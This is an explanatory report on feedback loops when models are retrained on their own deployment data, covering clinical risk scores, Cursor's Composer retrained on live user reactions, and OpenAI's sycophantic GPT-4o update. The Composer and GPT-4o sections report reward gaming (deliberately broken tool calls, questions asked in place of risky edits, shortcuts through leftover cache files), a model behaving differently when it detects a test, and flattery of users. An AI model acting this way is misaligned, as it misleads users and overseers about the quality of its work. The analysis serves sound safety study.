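An ordinary release gate would select the harmful version because it has the lower error on the first month's records. Its prediction of 10% has an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the original prediction of 50%.

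Treatment also makes monitoring based on the model's errors unreliable. Suppose a monitor tracks precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate. The model is as good as before, but precision falls from 50% on records from before launch to 10% in use because the model is helping to prevent 40 cases a month. If an operator responded by switching the model off, those cases would return.

Training on the full history only delays the problem. If the history starts with one month of untreated patients, the estimated risk falls to 30% after one month of alerts and to 18% after four, at which point the alerts stop. If it starts with a year of untreated patients, the alerts would last just over three years.

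Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed what happens when a hospital keeps retraining on only the latest round of data. Even if the model fits the data perfectly and the patients never change, its predictions can swing between two values forever, as in the table. They can also settle at a value where the model correctly predicts its own effect, but this isn't necessarily a good outcome. Suppose doctors treat in proportion to the score, so that

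risk after treatment = 50% − 0.8 × predicted risk.

Successive versions predict 50%, 10%, 42%, 16.4% and so on, settling at about 28%. The model is then accurate, since about 28 of the 100 patients do deteriorate, but full treatment would have kept the number at 10.

A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it forecasts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps doctors decide who should receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't receive ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for this group.

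In this case, the monitor would show the model performing well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a model can rank patients just as well after launch and still cause harm, and that worse ranking may indicate a benefit. Accuracy after launch is therefore a poor guide to whether a model helps patients.

### Simulations on intensive-care records

The best-known measurements of this effect come from a simulation using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) changed some of the outcomes in real records, as if doctors had acted on a model's predictions.

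In their first scenario, a model predicted deaths in intensive care. They divided the Boston records into ten equal periods and retrained the model after each one, resetting its alert threshold each time to catch 90% of deaths. In the mildest version, doctors' responses to the model prevented 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. After one retraining, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, which raised false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the worked example. Shuffling the admission dates made little difference, so changes in the patients over time were probably not the main cause of the decline.

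The 5% figure may overstate how sensitive the effect is to treatment, because Vaid and colleagues also assumed that neglect harmed 1% of the patients the model correctly judged to be safe. If one patient in ten dies, 1,000 admissions would include four or five prevented deaths and about four added ones, so neglect could account for nearly half of the altered outcomes. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining damages a model even with little or no neglect, but these specificity figures include the effect of neglect.

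A hospital can damage a model's training data before it uses that model. In the second scenario, the hospital was already using a model for acute kidney injury when the model for deaths was built. Preventing kidney injuries also prevented some deaths, which changed the records the new model learned from. Of 1,074 deaths in those records, 404 followed a kidney injury. At the lowest setting, the kidney model removed 18 of those 404 deaths, and the new model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63. When half of the correct kidney warnings prevented an injury, the kidney model removed 185 deaths, and the new model's specificity was 0.54.

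The third scenario had no retraining. Two models made predictions for the same patient, and acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition enough to make the other out of date. When doctors acted on 75% of correct warnings, one model's accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.33 and the other's from 0.49 to 0.35. Issuing new predictions whenever treatment changes remedies this.

The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports that specificity fell by a relative 9% to 39% after one retraining in the first scenario and 8% to 15% in the second. It concludes that no updating method seems to work everywhere. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the team advised developers to simulate their updating strategy at each hospital before using it there.

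### Evidence from hospitals that use a model

A simulation can't show how strongly doctors' responses alter real records. More recent evidence concerns the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Each system had fine-tuned this version on its own past records. The first version had been sending alerts at all four before the switch, so it may have influenced the treatment of some patients in those records.

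The second version was still better everywhere, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But Epic had also changed the type of model, and nobody trained a comparison version on unaffected records, so the improvement doesn't show that feedback is harmless. The rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch, so the new alerts may have prevented few cases and therefore altered few of the outcomes a third version would learn from.

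Alerts could even add sepsis cases to the records. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction and doctors had taken a body fluid culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that prompted doctors to order the culture and antibiotics could therefore turn a patient with organ dysfunction into a recorded sepsis case.

How strong the feedback is also depends on what the model is used for. Williams and colleagues propose using the Perth admission forecasts, which have so far been tested only in replays, to help bed managers plan. That use would probably change individual outcomes much less than flagging patients for treatment would.

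### Gains at a new hospital and losses at the original

New data can also damage a model when nobody has acted on its predictions. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined 416 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Manufacturers had updated 101 of them, but only six reported retraining on new data. The true number may be higher, since many filings mention only unspecified algorithm improvements. The most common update, made to 55 devices, added a new task, such as finding fractures in more parts of the body.

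To see what retraining might do, the team trained models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays from Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 images from one of the other hospitals and tested it at both. The figures are AUROCs before and after fine-tuning:

| Original hospital | New hospital | Result at new hospital | Result at original hospital |
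|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

The models gained 0.075 on average at the new hospital and lost 0.176 at the original one. The loss was larger than the gain in five of the six cases.

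Differences between the hospitals can't explain all of this. A model trained only at Beth Israel scored 0.799 at Stanford, but Stanford's own model scored 0.688 there after fine-tuning on Beth Israel images. In all six cases, the fine-tuned model did worse at its original hospital than a model that had never seen that hospital's images. The training method probably contributed. Wu and colleagues let every weight change and mixed in no images from the original hospital, which makes catastrophic forgetting more likely. They acknowledge that freezing some layers or mixing the data could change the results. The experiment shows that a simple update can badly reduce performance, but it doesn't show that a shared model has to fail.

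### Recording treatment

The most obvious remedy for the feedback problem is to record which patients doctors treated because of an alert. Vaid and colleagues tested two ways of using such a record. One removed treated patients from the training data, and the other gave the model an extra input showing whether doctors had acted on a prediction. Both helped, but neither fully restored performance.

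In the worked example, removing the treated patients would remove all 100 high-risk patients and leave the model no examples of that pattern. The extra input doesn't help either, because the data contain no untreated patients with the same measurements for comparison. It can even mislead the model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may learn that treatment is a sign of high risk.

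In a related approach, *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) gives the model its own prediction as an input when it forecasts the final outcome. This greatly improved accuracy in some settings, including tests on breast cancer data. But greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better care, since the ECMO model was also accurate.

### Withholding alerts from a random group

A hospital can instead choose some patients at random, calculate no score for them, and train the next version on their records. Doctors treat these patients as they would if the model didn't exist, so their outcomes show the risk without it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) argues that scored patients whom doctors chose not to treat can't replace this random group. Doctors may have left them untreated because they looked healthier than their records suggested.

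Suppose the emergency department withholds alerts for 10 of its 100 high-risk patients each month. About five of the 10 deteriorate instead of one, so the monthly total rises from 10 to 14. That is still below the average of 30 when retraining switches the alerts on and off. But a locked model would keep the total at 10 as long as nothing drifted, so withholding alerts prevents more deterioration than locking the model only if drift would otherwise cause more than four extra cases a month.

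In practice the group can be a much smaller share of patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues considered a score that helps doctors decide who should take aspirin, based on the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. They assumed a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years and used synthetic data to estimate how the score's accuracy improves with more training cases. Their two methods gave best group sizes of about 10,300 and 13,300 pregnancies, with roughly 8,170 expected cases of pre-eclampsia overall.

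The paper gives two figures for the risk without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%. In a group of 10,300 women without scores, these imply about 17 or 32 extra cases. Giving no one a score would cause about 630 or 1,230. The women in the group face the added risk, while later patients benefit.

The method assumes that patients change gradually between updates and that doctors treat unscored patients as if the model did not exist. Doctors who have learned how the model tends to score patients may apply that knowledge to unscored patients too. A hospital can reduce this problem by assigning whole teams to work with or without the model.

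Ansari and colleagues object that once alerts are part of standard care, withholding them from some patients may put those patients at risk or unfairly deprive them of resources. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without such a group, a badly updated model's errors affect everyone. The method is easier to defend for tooth decay than for sepsis, and they accept that it is unsuitable where leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable.

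### Causal adjustment

Causal adjustment tries to estimate what would have happened without the model, so nobody has to go without alerts. Ansari and colleagues correct a monitor's precision figure with

corrected precision = observed precision − (effect of the model on the overall rate of deterioration) / (share of patients flagged).

Suppose the emergency department has 1,000 patients, including the 100 high-risk patients. Treatment lowers their risk by 40 percentage points, and the model causes 10% of all patients to receive it, so the model's effect is −0.4 × 0.1 = −0.04. The corrected precision is 0.10 + 0.04/0.10 = 0.50, which matches the true precision.

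In the team's simulations, raising the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points distorted observed precision by about 65% and sensitivity by about 40%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones.

The accuracy of the result depends on the estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital thought treatment lowered risk by 20 points instead of 40, it would calculate a precision of 30%. This mistake is easy to make because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, which can make the treatment look less effective than it is. The hospital has to account for everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, and it can't test whether it has done so. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts.

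The correction repairs the monitor but not the training data, because it implies that 40 of the 90 flagged patients who stayed well would have deteriorated without treatment but doesn't identify them. For retraining, Balcarcel and colleagues discuss models that predict each patient's outcome under a given treatment. In the example, such a model would give a risk of 50% without early treatment and 10% with it, and the hospital would base its alerts on the first figure. Ideally, these models learn from randomised trials, which can take years. If they learn from ordinary records instead, they again depend on the hospital having measured everything that matters.

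Liley and colleagues also suggest fixing in advance which treatment each score leads to, so that analysts know how the model changed each patient's care. This would leave doctors less room for judgment.

### Separate limits and local models

The other remedies deal with differences between hospitals. A release gate can set a minimum score for each hospital instead of for the average. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the NIH model on Beth Israel images, its average AUROC across the two hospitals rose from 0.740 to 0.787, even though it fell by 0.144 at NIH. Separate minimums would block such an update, provided each hospital has enough labelled cases for testing.

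Hospitals may also need separate alert thresholds. Wong and colleagues had to set the second Epic model's threshold at 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold.

Wu and colleagues go further and propose that regulators allow a different model at each hospital. Training on one hospital's data then can't harm patients at another, but each hospital needs enough cases to train and test its own model. Local models don't solve the feedback problem and could make it worse. All of a local model's new data come from patients whose care it may have influenced, while a shared model could also learn from hospitals that don't use it yet.

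Local models also increase the number of patients whose alerts must be withheld. Under the assumptions of Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, the best size for this group grows with the square root of the number of patients, so a population four times as large needs a group only twice as large. If 40 similar hospitals each kept their own group, together they would withhold alerts from about six times as many patients as they would with one shared model.

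## Composer: a coding model retrained every few hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI model, Composer, that proposes changes to a program. The programmer keeps the changes, rewrites them or complains. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer on these reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor gets most of its training data within an hour, whereas a hospital that retrains its model every month has to wait for patients' outcomes before it can start.

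### Learning from users' reactions

Cursor retrains Composer by reinforcement learning, which makes actions with high rewards more likely and actions with low rewards less likely. The company first trained a model on live users with Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

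0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so a model trained on this reward learns to show nothing when the chance is lower. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the drop was mainly in suggestions that users didn't accept.

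The method works properly only if the training data come from the version being trained. Suppose users of yesterday's version preferred its shorter explanations, and an update then makes all explanations shorter. If Cursor trained on yesterday's data again, the explanations would get even shorter, although nobody had yet reacted to the new ones. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor therefore has to release each version quickly to get data for the next one, and a longer safety test before release would make the training less effective.

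Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding sessions, where mistakes don't affect users. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplies infrastructure for the training, explained that a simulation can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. A real request produces only one attempt, so the reward is noisier, and a strange answer reaches the user. But simulations imitate the programmer much less accurately than they imitate the computer. Federico Cassano, who led Cursor's research on Composer 2, added that the model sometimes detects that an environment is fake and behaves differently.

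### From one version to the next

Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, from sessions with the current version.
2. Its software converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to change all the weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the candidate on its test suites to look for significant regressions.
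5. If the results are good, the candidate goes live behind "Auto", the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user.

Cursor has not published the reward. Cassano said only that it uses signals that a user was "happy or sad" with the model's output. It may resemble two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around the model, which Heule and Katz describe in *Continually improving our agent harness*. One is the share of the model's code that is still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the other, a second language model reads the user's replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message.

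The main test suite at the release gate is CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's own engineers. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* lists correctness, code quality, efficiency and interaction with the user among the qualities CursorBench measures. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes additional, smaller tests for the next model, including how it handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, and whether it leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question. The report lists no security test.

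Jain reports that checks on live traffic catch regressions that the test suites miss, for example when an answer passes an automatic grader but works badly for the programmer. Some bad versions therefore have to reach users before Cursor can identify them.

Cursor replaces the CursorBench tasks every few months. At one release every five hours, about 430 releases would be tested on the same tasks in three months. Jackson and colleagues do not say how large a regression has to be to block a release, or whether they compare candidates with any version older than the last. If they compare each candidate only with the last version, small losses could add up, as they can in a long series of medical updates. They also describe no limit on how far the weights may move.

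### What the A/B test measured

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that persisted in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but the first two changes are small. They are probably relative changes, although the account doesn't specify this. If users had expressed dissatisfaction in 10% of follow-up messages before, the new share would be 9.69%, or about three fewer such messages per 1,000.

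Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals. Under the same assumption, a test would need about 140,000 messages in each group to detect such a small fall reliably, and more if many came from the same people. Cursor probably has enough traffic, since Tab alone was handling over 400 million requests a day in 2025. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but outsiders can't rule it out. They also don't say how long an edit had to last to count as persistent, or how many releases separated the versions in the test.

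A larger problem is that the first two measures seem close to what Cursor trains the model to improve. Better results on them show that the training works, but they are weaker evidence that the code is better. Cursor does not report the number of bugs or security flaws in the code that users kept, which would be a more independent measure.

### Broken tool calls on difficult tasks

Composer works on a program by calling tools that read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so those attempts never received a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

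Suppose success earns +1, failure −1 and a discarded attempt 0. If the model's chance of success is p, a genuine attempt earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

This is negative whenever p is below one half, so on those tasks a broken call gets a higher reward on average than a genuine attempt. With a 30% chance of success, a genuine attempt gets −0.4 on average and a broken call gets 0. Tab's reward works the same way, but there the model gets the 0 for showing no suggestion, which is what Cursor wants when a suggestion is likely to be wrong.

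Training could not have reinforced the broken calls directly, because it never used those examples. It probably made them more likely indirectly, by repeatedly lowering the probability of genuine attempts on difficult tasks. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so that decrease had to raise the probability of other outputs.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. With a penalty of −1, a broken call is never better than a genuine attempt, but with a penalty of −0.2, it would still earn a higher reward on average whenever the attempt's chance of success was below 40%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the size of the penalty or explain how they discovered the problem.

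Heule and Katz describe an alarm that might catch it, which goes off when tool errors rise well above the normal rate for that tool and model. Because the model changes every five hours, the alarm's reliability depends on how Cursor sets the normal rate. If Cursor recalculates it for each version, errors could rise slowly over dozens of releases without triggering the alarm.

The penalty also gets weaker as sessions get longer. In a session with hundreds of tool calls, one bad call hardly affects the final reward, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. For Composer 2.5, Cursor began training on individual mistakes. It inserted a hint where the error occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the probabilities of the model's next outputs. It then trained the model to produce those probabilities without the hint.

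### Questions in place of edits

Composer's other failure was subtler because it involved asking clarifying questions, which Cursor wants the model to do when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so Composer began to avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a question whenever an edit was risky. Nothing in the reward made questions less attractive as they became more common, and the share of requests that led to an edit would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits.

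A failure like this can improve the statistics. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and users keep 90% of the edits, while the other 20 are hard and users keep 40%:

| | Edits made | Edits kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model edits on every request | 100 | 72 + 8 = 80 | 80% |
| Model asks questions on half of the hard requests | 90 | 72 + 4 = 76 | 84% |

The share of edits that persist has risen by four percentage points, but users get four fewer useful edits, at least until they answer the questions. Cursor's A/B results do not include the editing rate, so a small effect of this kind could have contributed to the 2.28% rise. A test of whether the model leaves code alone would not detect this effect either, because a model that rarely edits would pass.

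### Do real users make exploitation easier to notice?

Jackson and colleagues accept that a model trained on live users has more opportunities to exploit its reward, because any step between collecting the data and calculating the reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that the exploits are also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users who are trying to get their work done will object, which alerts the developers to the problem.

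Their own examples give this argument limited support. They say monitoring revealed the drop in edits, and they don't mention user complaints in either case. In the first case, the discard rule removed the sessions in which a user might have objected. Complaints can help only if they affect the reward or someone at Cursor reads them.

Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on tasks that required the model to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one case, the model worked out part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found both workarounds with AI monitoring tools.

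They also point out that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. Both failures occurred because the reward did not capture it. Users' reactions are an imperfect guide to what they want. According to a study reported by Cursor, whether users accept an edit depends partly on their own threshold for applying generated code. Acceptance of the agent's code rose by about 6% with each standard deviation of experience, so a change in who uses Composer could change its rewards even if the code stayed the same. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, argued that people sometimes accept code because fixing it would be more work. Users may also reward flattery, as they did with GPT-4o.

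Programmers also have more code to check. According to Cursor, AI edits per developer nearly tripled during 2026, and the median pull request (a set of changes submitted for review) more than doubled in size. Reviewers probably give each line less attention as a result.

Cursor's argument is therefore strongest for failures that get in the user's way, such as a tool that doesn't run or a model that keeps asking questions, and much weaker for flaws in code that seems to work.

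### Harms that appear after many releases

Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read the customer database by typing a specially constructed username. The programmer tests the page, keeps the code and moves on to the next feature. Cursor's system could record this as a success within an hour.

If someone discovers the flaw 60 days later, Cursor could have released 288 more versions by then, and users could have rewarded many of them for writing similar code. Measuring persistence over a longer period would not help, because a flaw that nobody notices stays in the codebase and counts as a success. The hospital alarm log likewise recorded missed errors as correct answers.

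Training could even favour the unsafe code. In a hypothetical example, users keep 93% of quick, simple edits and 90% of longer, more secure ones. Over 10,000 edits of each kind, the quick edits produce 300 more successes. If 2% of the quick edits lead to a security incident months later, they also cause 200 incidents, none of which affect the reward. Cursor has published nothing that shows whether Composer's code has become more or less secure.

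Rollback does little about this kind of harm. Cursor can restore an earlier version of the model within hours, but the code that later versions wrote remains in customers' programs until someone finds and repairs it. Jain describes a tool called Cursor Blame that traces code back to the request that produced it, which the company already uses to build CursorBench. If Cursor also records which version handled each request, it could use the tool to find other code written by the versions that produced a flaw.

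Another commenter on Hacker News suggested that Cursor needs evidence from much later, such as whether the code is still running after two months and how many incidents it has caused. Cursor now sells tools that could collect some of this evidence. In *Bots for the last mile*, Lalkaka announced two of them in September 2026. One follows a change into live use and flags regressions, and the other looks for security flaws. The March account does not mention using such evidence in the reward.

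Using the security findings in the release gate would be safer than using them in the reward. If Cursor rewarded Composer for code in which the security tool found no flaws, the model might learn to write flaws that the tool misses, much as language models trained against a probe can learn to evade it. Cursor could also keep a random group of users on one version for several months, like the hospital holdout groups, and compare security flaws in their code with those in code from the changing versions. Cursor would need access to customers' incident records, which many companies would be reluctant to share.

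Attackers could exploit the delay. A third commenter asked whether a small group of users could repeatedly choose a malicious software package for some niche task until Composer began to recommend it to everyone. For common tasks, large training batches dilute the influence of a few accounts, but a niche task has few honest users to offset the attackers' choices. Jackson and colleagues describe no defence against this.

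### Later versions and similar systems

A few weeks after the release of Composer 2, Cassano confirmed that Cursor was still training on live users and releasing updates every few hours. The company was trying to shorten the cycle but expected to lengthen it later, as the model took on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users will eventually check on such tasks only every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer but more informative, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. A longer cycle would leave more time for testing, though still far less than a security flaw can take to surface.

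It is unclear whether the loop is still running. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). A month earlier, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) had reported the first jointly trained model. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks and environments but does not mention retraining on live users. Cursor's November ranking of coding models includes two versions of Grok and no version of Composer. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor became Grok Build at the end of that month.

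Detailed accounts of comparable systems are rare. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system for code completion that also uses acceptance and rejection as its reward. An A/B test then compares the trained model with the original, and the developers deploy the new model only if users accept more of its suggestions. Comparing with the original gives some protection against small losses that add up. But the system needs fresh data, so some users receive intermediate versions before the A/B test. The test also measures acceptance, which the model was trained to increase, so it would not detect a flaw that users don't notice when they accept a suggestion.

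## GPT-4o: an update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

OpenAI also trains ChatGPT partly on users' reactions, though it releases new versions much less often than Cursor does. It made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in the model's first year. In April 2025 it released a sycophantic version, which flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the users who tried it first had liked it, but the company withdrew it within days.

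OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Complaints started at once. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. More worryingly, the model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

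By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This was quick because it didn't change the weights, but it only reduced the problem. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, taking about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a Tuesday post in which chief executive Sam Altman wrote that free users had the old version back and paid users were still waiting.

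### How approval became a reward

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals score a response for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and their relative weights determine what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

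OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a quarter of the total weight, the honest reply still wins:

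honest = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725

flattering = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.600

Now suppose a second change gives another quarter of the weight to a different measure of what users like, which gives each reply the same score as the first measure did. Either change alone is harmless, but when both are made, the honest reply gets 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70, so training rewards flattery.

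OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither of its accounts gives the real weights or describes retraining the model without the thumbs data to confirm the cause. The explanation is still plausible, because a thumbs-up records whether someone liked a reply, not whether the reply was good for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them instead of giving better answers.

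### The measure missing from the release gate

OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence about the candidate:

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |
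| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model behaved as intended | Some thought it felt slightly off |

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests in the gate measured it, so a sycophantic model could pass. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

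The A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more of, so it was not independent confirmation. Composer's A/B test had a similar weakness, but flattery is harder to detect from users' reactions than Composer's known exploits were, because many people enjoy being flattered.

The usage figures had the same bias. OpenAI had narrowed many versions down to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, then tested those on users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. People can return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it flatters them, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

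### Testers' doubts and the decision to release

The two sources differ on how clearly testers identified the problem. OpenAI writes that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told them the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. They place this before the release, which would make the warning more specific than OpenAI's version suggests.

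The testers could object but could not formally block the release. Only a failed safety test could do that, and the safety tests mostly covered other harms. Whoever approved the launch could also have stopped it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but none of the accounts names the person who made the final decision. OpenAI says it was wrong to choose the positive signals from users over the testers' subjective doubts.

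There was a reasonable case for trusting the numbers. A few experts can have unusual tastes, and a company that withheld every update someone disliked would release very little. But how much a good score should count depends on whether a faulty candidate would have got one too. Suppose that out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are sycophantic and 900 are sound. Users like 90% of the sycophantic ones and 60% of the sound ones. Among those that users like, testers object to 60% of the sycophantic candidates and 10% of the sound ones:

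| | Sycophantic | Sound | Share sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Users like it | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Users like it and testers object | 54 | 54 | 50% |

With these invented figures, a good A/B result slightly raises the chance that a candidate is sycophantic, and an objection from the testers then raises it to one in two. That would justify delaying the update but not abandoning it. OpenAI could have left the A/B test running while people compared a sample of HH's replies with the old version's and counted the flattering ones.

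### Rollback to a version with the same fault

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. The company described GG's behaviour as more balanced, but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The problem with this rollback was that GG had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it had no routine way to measure how much milder the fault was or to find the last version without it. Drift was probably not a problem, since GG was only a month old.

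Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish how often the chatbot caused or worsened a crisis. But their article describes harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer of 2025, and HH was in general use for only a few days, so withdrawing it can't have removed the whole problem.

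### What each stage of a release can detect

A staged release limits how many people a bad candidate reaches before someone notices. The developer can first run the candidate on copies of live requests while users see only the current version's answers. This reveals crashes, slow responses and changed answers without putting users at risk. An emergency department could also wait to see which patients became seriously ill, then check which version had ranked them better, though the current version's ranking would have influenced some of their treatment.

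Unseen running can miss problems in a chatbot because users never react to the candidate's replies, and after the first message the candidate continues a conversation shaped by the current version. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, found that 94% of the failures it recorded came after the model's first reply. A candidate that flatters a user a little more with each reply could not build up this flattery while running unseen.

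The developer next shows the candidate to a small share of users. This can catch common, obvious faults and limits how many people they affect. Which faults it catches depends largely on who takes part. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a release that began, at the US government's request, with a small group of trusted partners. Such a group may find faults that appear in demanding professional work, but it is unlikely to include many people who rely on a chatbot for comfort.

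The developer needs randomised groups to find out whether the candidate caused a change. If it compared this week's users with last week's, a holiday or a news event could explain the difference. A chatbot developer should assign each person to one version for the whole trial, because switching versions would blur effects that build up over many conversations. In the emergency department, patients compete for places in a single queue, so the hospital would randomise whole shifts. A randomised trial can reliably detect average differences, but only in what the developer measures, and it can miss harm to a small group.

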